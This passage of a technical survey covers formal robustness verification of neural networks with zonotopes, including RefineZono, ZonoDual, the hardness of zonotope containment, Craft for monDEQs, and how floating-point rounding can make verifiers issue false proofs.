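which ranges over [−1, 2]. With n such inputs, the true minimum is still 0, but DeepZ's lower bound is −n/2. The errors add up because each ReLU has its own input and its own error symbol, so nothing cancels.

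The error also spreads to later layers. Suppose the next layer computes t = ReLU(s) and a skip connection then subtracts s. Since s is never negative, t equals s and the result is 0.

| Analysis | Range of s | Range of t | Range of t − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| DeepZ | [−1, 2] | [−2/3, 2] | [−2/3, 1] |
| DeepZ with the box's ranges | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | 0 |

DeepZ treats the second ReLU as unstable and adds an unnecessary error. The box analysis finds that this ReLU is stable, but it cannot cancel s. A verifier that runs both analyses and uses the narrower range at each neuron gets the exact answer. This remedy requires the least computation because the box analysis adds very little.

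### Splitting the inputs

Splitting both inputs of this example at zero produces four regions with no unstable ReLUs, so zonotopes are exact in each. In general, halving the range of every input produces 2ᵈ regions for d inputs, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. If a ReLU's input range is halved but still includes zero at the same relative position, its error term is only halved, so one round of splits is often not enough.

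Splitting the input set therefore works best for networks with few inputs. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) used it to prove a property known to be hard for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs. The proof divided the input set into 6,300 regions and took 227 seconds, over four times as fast as the best earlier verifier. For images, verifiers usually split on unstable ReLUs instead.

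### Tightening the ranges with a solver

The same paper introduced RefineZono, which tightens the ranges [l, u] that DeepZ uses at each ReLU. After an affine layer, it uses a solver to compute the smallest and largest values of selected neurons. The solver is given either a mixed-integer program that describes all the earlier ReLUs exactly, or a faster linear program that replaces each unstable ReLU with its triangle.

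The paper's example extends the small network with inputs between 0 and 1 and hidden values r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The second layer computes

p = ReLU(r₁ − r₂ + 1) and q = ReLU(r₁ − r₂ − 1),

and the two output scores are 2p + q + 1.25 and p − q + 1. The task is to prove that the first score is always higher.

The true range of r₁ − r₂ is [0, 2], but DeepZ computes [−0.5, 2]. The input to q therefore appears to range over [−1.5, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. DeepZ's final ranges for the scores, [1.65, 8.25] and [1.5, 3.6], overlap. Subtracting the affine forms doesn't prove the property either, because it gives a lower bound of −0.45 for the difference.

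RefineZono corrects the range of q's input with a mixed-integer program. At the last layer, it uses a linear program to show that the first score is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, which proves the property. The zonotope alone still could not prove it. The corrected range gives q's affine form a steeper slope, which lets the difference between the two scores' affine forms fall to −0.75, lower than before. The proof succeeds because RefineZono keeps the solver's ranges alongside the zonotope.

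Mixed-integer programs get harder to solve as networks get deeper, so on most fully connected networks RefineZono uses them only in layers 2 to 4 and linear programs after that. It ranks neurons by the width of their range and the size of their outgoing weights, and gives the solver about a second for each. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid bound. When Singh and colleagues reversed the ranking on the largest fully connected network, RefineZono failed to verify two images that it had verified with the original ranking.

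The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each tool proved robust, and the average time per image. DeepPoly is a verifier with the same precision as CROWN.

| Network | δ | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | DeepZ time | RefineZono time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 0.6 s | 194 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 0.02 | 28% | 44% | 59% | 1.0 s | 246 s |
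| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 3.7 s | 826 s |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 1.4 s | 748 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 7 s | 193 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 665 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 100 | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% | 4.0 s | 765 s |

On the networks with ordinary training, RefineZono proved considerably more than DeepZ but took hundreds of times as long. RefineZono took about a quarter as long on ConvBig as on ConvSmall, even though ConvBig has almost ten times as many neurons. This is because ConvBig's training made it provably robust, so few neurons needed the solver.

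RefineZono can also run as an exact verifier. It tries DeepZ first and, if that fails, solves a mixed-integer program for the whole network. On an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons, this took an average of 28 seconds per image. The same kind of program took 123 seconds with ranges from interval arithmetic and 35 seconds with ranges from linear programs. Zonotopes were thus a good compromise between the speed of intervals and the precision of linear programs.

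### Zonotopes inside a dual problem

ZonoDual, by Jordan and colleagues, uses zonotopes in a different kind of optimisation to find a lower bound on a network's output. In a network with two hidden layers, z₁ and z₂ are the inputs to the first and second layers of ReLUs, so z₂ = W·ReLU(z₁), and the output is vᵀReLU(z₂). ZonoDual drops the equation connecting z₁ and z₂ and adds a penalty ρᵀ(z₂ − W·ReLU(z₁)) to the output, where ρ is a vector of multipliers. The penalty is zero for every actual network input, so for any ρ the minimum of the new expression is never above the true minimum.

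The problem now separates into two smaller ones:

minimise vᵀReLU(z₂) + ρᵀz₂ over the possible z₂,
minimise −ρᵀW·ReLU(z₁) over the possible z₁.

The sum of the two minima is a valid lower bound, and the verifier adjusts ρ step by step to raise it. Earlier methods of this type let z₁ and z₂ range over boxes, so they could minimise over each neuron separately. Jordan and colleagues use zonotopes, which exclude many impossible combinations of neuron values.

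In the earlier example, DeepZ's lower bound on the difference between two ReLUs with the same input ε₁ is −0.5. A box allows the first input to be 0 while the second is 1, so its lower bound is −1. The zonotope of the two inputs is the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), where the difference is exactly 0.

Jordan and colleagues prove that minimising such an expression over a zonotope is NP-hard in general, because it is equivalent to verifying a network with one hidden layer. ZonoDual therefore divides the neurons of a layer into pairs and projects the zonotope onto each pair. The minimum over each projection must lie at a corner, at a point where its boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. With m generators, a projection has at most 2m corners, so the verifier can check all the candidates quickly. Once it has found good multipliers, it merges some pairs into larger groups and computes a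 final, tighter bound with a mixed-integer solver, which it can stop early.

For the same multipliers, the bound is at least as tight as with boxes, because the pairs still exclude points that the box contains. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Jordan and colleagues report bounds that are tighter than those from the linear program built from triangles and take less time to compute.

### Is one zonotope inside another?

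Some analyses also have to decide whether one zonotope lies inside another. This is true exactly when all the corners of the first lie inside the second. Each corner is easy to test with a linear program, but there can be a huge number of them. A zonotope with 20 generators has at most 40 corners in two dimensions, but can have up to 524,288 in ten.

Comparing the zonotopes' extents in every direction leads to an equivalent question about neural networks. If both zonotopes have their centre at the origin, the one with generators gᵢ lies inside the one with generators hⱼ exactly when

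Σ|wᵀgᵢ| − Σ|wᵀhⱼ| ≤ 0 for every direction w.

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), the left side is the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input w. Deciding containment therefore means checking whether this network's output is ever positive.

Kulmburg and Althoff proved in 2021 that the problem is coNP-complete. That left open whether it becomes manageable in low dimensions. Listing all corners of a zonotope with n generators in d dimensions takes time of order nᵈ⁻¹ times a polynomial in the input length N. A better algorithm might take time f(d)·Nᶜ, where c does not depend on d.

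*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that deciding whether one zonotope is not contained in another is W[1]-hard with respect to d. W[1] is a class of problems that includes finding a clique, a group of k mutually connected nodes, in a graph. If containment had an algorithm with running time f(d)·Nᶜ, every problem in W[1] would have an algorithm of the same kind in its own parameter, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

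The proof turns a clique problem into a network. The nodes of the graph have k colours, and the task is to find a clique with one node of each colour. Each node gets a number, chosen so that all sums of two numbers differ, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. The network has one input per colour. Three ReLUs form a narrow spike that outputs 1 when an input equals the number of a node of its colour. Other spikes output 1 when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two connected nodes. Each of the k inputs and k(k − 1)/2 pairs of inputs adds at most 1, so the total reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 only if the clique exists. Otherwise it is at least 1 lower. Subtracting a suitable constant makes the output positive exactly when there is a clique. Adding one more input removes the biases, so the zonotopes have only k + 1 dimensions.

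The original theorem also excludes any running time of the form f(d)·N^o(d), in which the exponent of N grows more slowly than d. This part assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than the hypothesis allows, so this part is no longer supported. W[1]-hardness does not depend on that hypothesis. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a possible replacement that Szeider proposed, which assumes that a particular clique problem on a k × k grid is hard. This assumption implies the old bound for finding cliques, and the construction above would carry that bound over to containment.

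The theorem means that having few inputs does not by itself make exact verification easy. For networks with ℓ layers, including the output layer, deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in the number of inputs. However, these results concern only exact answers in the worst case, so a verifier that may answer "unknown" can still be fast.

### Networks that repeat a layer

Containment matters most for networks that repeat one computation until the result stops changing. In a monDEQ, a network of this type, the state z satisfies

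z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b)

for the input x, and a restriction on W guarantees that there is exactly one solution, called the fixpoint. A program finds it by iterating, but the number of steps depends on the input, so a verifier can't simply process a fixed list of layers.

The standard method for loops encloses the states of all iterations in one shape. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* shows that this is unnecessary, because only the fixpoints affect the output. Its tool, Craft, repeats the abstract step until the new shape lies inside the previous one. No real iteration that starts inside the shape can then leave it. Since every real iteration converges to the fixpoint for its input, the shape contains the fixpoints of all permitted inputs.

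Craft can then tighten the shape with further steps. A fixpoint doesn't change when the program applies the step to it, so if it lies in one shape, it also lies in the next, even if the next shape is not inside the previous one.

The paper's example has two inputs near (0.2, 0.5), each of which can vary by 0.05, and a label that depends on whether z₁ − z₂ is positive. The difference is about 0.038 at the centre and never falls below 0.015. The standard method can't prove the label because its range for the difference includes 0, but Craft can because its range stays above 0.

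Craft must test containment after many of its steps. Sadraddini and Tedrake's approximate test solves a linear program, and its running time grows roughly with the sixth power of the number of dimensions p, so it is impractical above about 50 dimensions. Craft instead uses CH-Zonotopes, which have p linearly independent generators and a box part. Craft's containment test for them takes time proportional to p³ if the number of generators stays proportional to p.

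The test is simple when the centres coincide and there are no box parts. Let the outer shape have generators (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the inner one (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Writing the inner generators in terms of the outer ones gives

(1, 0) = 0.5·(2, 0)
(0, 0.5) = −0.25·(2, 0) + 0.5·(1, 1).

The absolute coefficients add up to 0.75 for (2, 0) and 0.5 for (1, 1). Neither sum exceeds 1, so the inner shape fits. If the outer shape has A as its matrix of generators, a as its centre and b as its box part, and the inner shape has A′, a′ and b′, the full condition is

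|A⁻¹A′|·1 + |A⁻¹diag(max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b))|·1 ≤ 1,

where 1 is a vector of ones and the inequality must hold in every coordinate. The second term covers any part of the inner box or shift in the centre that the outer box cannot absorb.

This test accepts only shapes that fit, but it can reject some of them. For example, in one dimension, the outer form ε + β (where β is the symbol of the outer box part) and the inner form 2ε′ both range over [−2, 2], so the inner shape fits. The test rejects it because it compares the inner generator, of size 2, only with the outer generator, of size 1. Craft then has to keep iterating and may not find a proof.

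Craft keeps exactly p generators by regularly replacing the current ones with generators along their principal directions. The paper reports that Craft was about a hundred times faster than earlier verifiers for monDEQs, handled networks about ten times larger, and achieved 25% higher certified accuracy.

### Proofs that rounding can break

A false proof is more serious than the missed proofs described so far, and rounding can cause one. A slope of 1/3 has no exact binary representation, so a computer stores a nearby number. If the rounding error makes a zonotope slightly too small, the verifier could accept a network that is not robust.

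In DeepZ, Singh and colleagues replace every coefficient with an interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. They also add error terms because the order of additions affects floating-point results. Rounding inside the verifier can therefore enlarge the zonotope but can't make it exclude values it should contain.

But the deployed network also rounds, often differently from the analyzer. *No Soundness in the Real World* counts DeepZ among the methods that correctly bound the network in real arithmetic, but argues that this isn't enough for a network running on actual hardware. In 64-bit floating point, evaluating from left to right, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2⁵³. Plain interval arithmetic in the first order returns [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that a machine using the second order would produce.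 Graphics processors may change the order between runs.

Precision has a similar effect. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. An attacker can use such an expression as a switch, so that a network behaves normally in the verifier's arithmetic but changes its labels on the target machine. Networks built to detect the precision or order of operations misled every verifier tested in the paper.

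Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how often rounding causes false proofs in practice. The tests used a certifier that multiplies the size of the permitted change by a bound on how fast the network's scores can vary. The certifier is formally proved correct for real arithmetic and computes with exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors. It does not use zonotopes.

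For three ordinary image classifiers running on 32-bit numbers, Murray found false proofs, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances, a search around the certified test images found none. Rounding errors in these networks were much smaller than the safety margins.

An attacker who controls the weights can change this. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and cancelled it with an opposite bias in the output layer. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so much of the useful signal is lost to rounding. The classifier still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 images, and for 24 of them the search found a permitted change that altered the label. Similar changes to the classifiers for clothing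 images and CIFAR-10 led to 204 and 370 false proofs, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the proofs issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

A zonotope analysis in real arithmetic would be just as vulnerable. The large bias makes all ReLUs in the layer stable, so the zonotope passes through them without error. The output bias then moves the centre back. Outward rounding with 64-bit numbers would not reveal the problem, because neighbouring 64-bit numbers near one million are only about 10⁻¹⁰ apart.

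Murray separately bounds how far the deployed network's scores can drift from their real-arithmetic values, and requires a margin large enough to cover that drift as well. This method rejected every false proof that the searches found. It rejected few correct proofs except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. ERAN, a toolbox from the group behind DeepZ, also accounts for rounding in the deployed network. With 32-bit numbers, its GPU verifier proved almost nothing on four of five image classifiers, because its allowance for rounding was too large.

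Researchers can also limit what they claim, as Xie and Alanwar do by stating that their proofs for recurrent networks apply to real arithmetic and not to a deployed 32-bit version. They rechecked most of the proofs with outward rounding. Networks that use only integers avoid part of the problem because integer additions give the same result in any order, as long as no number grows too large for its format.

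### What a machine-checked proof covers

Programs that check mathematical proofs can rule out mistakes in a zonotope method's theory. ProveSound checked DeepZ's ReLU rule, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* used Isabelle to check the main results behind TwoSafe. A checked proof that a rule encloses every possible value applies to all networks and inputs that meet its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the enclosure is tight.

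The Isabelle results cover zonotopes with real coefficients, but the tool is a separate program that could contain bugs or round incorrectly. Murray checked the floating-point theory in another proof assistant, Rocq, and those theorems account for rounding. They assume that each operation rounds to the nearest floating-point number and that some standard facts about matrix norms hold. The certifier in Murray's experiments is a Python program with no formal proof, so its results depend on that code being correct.
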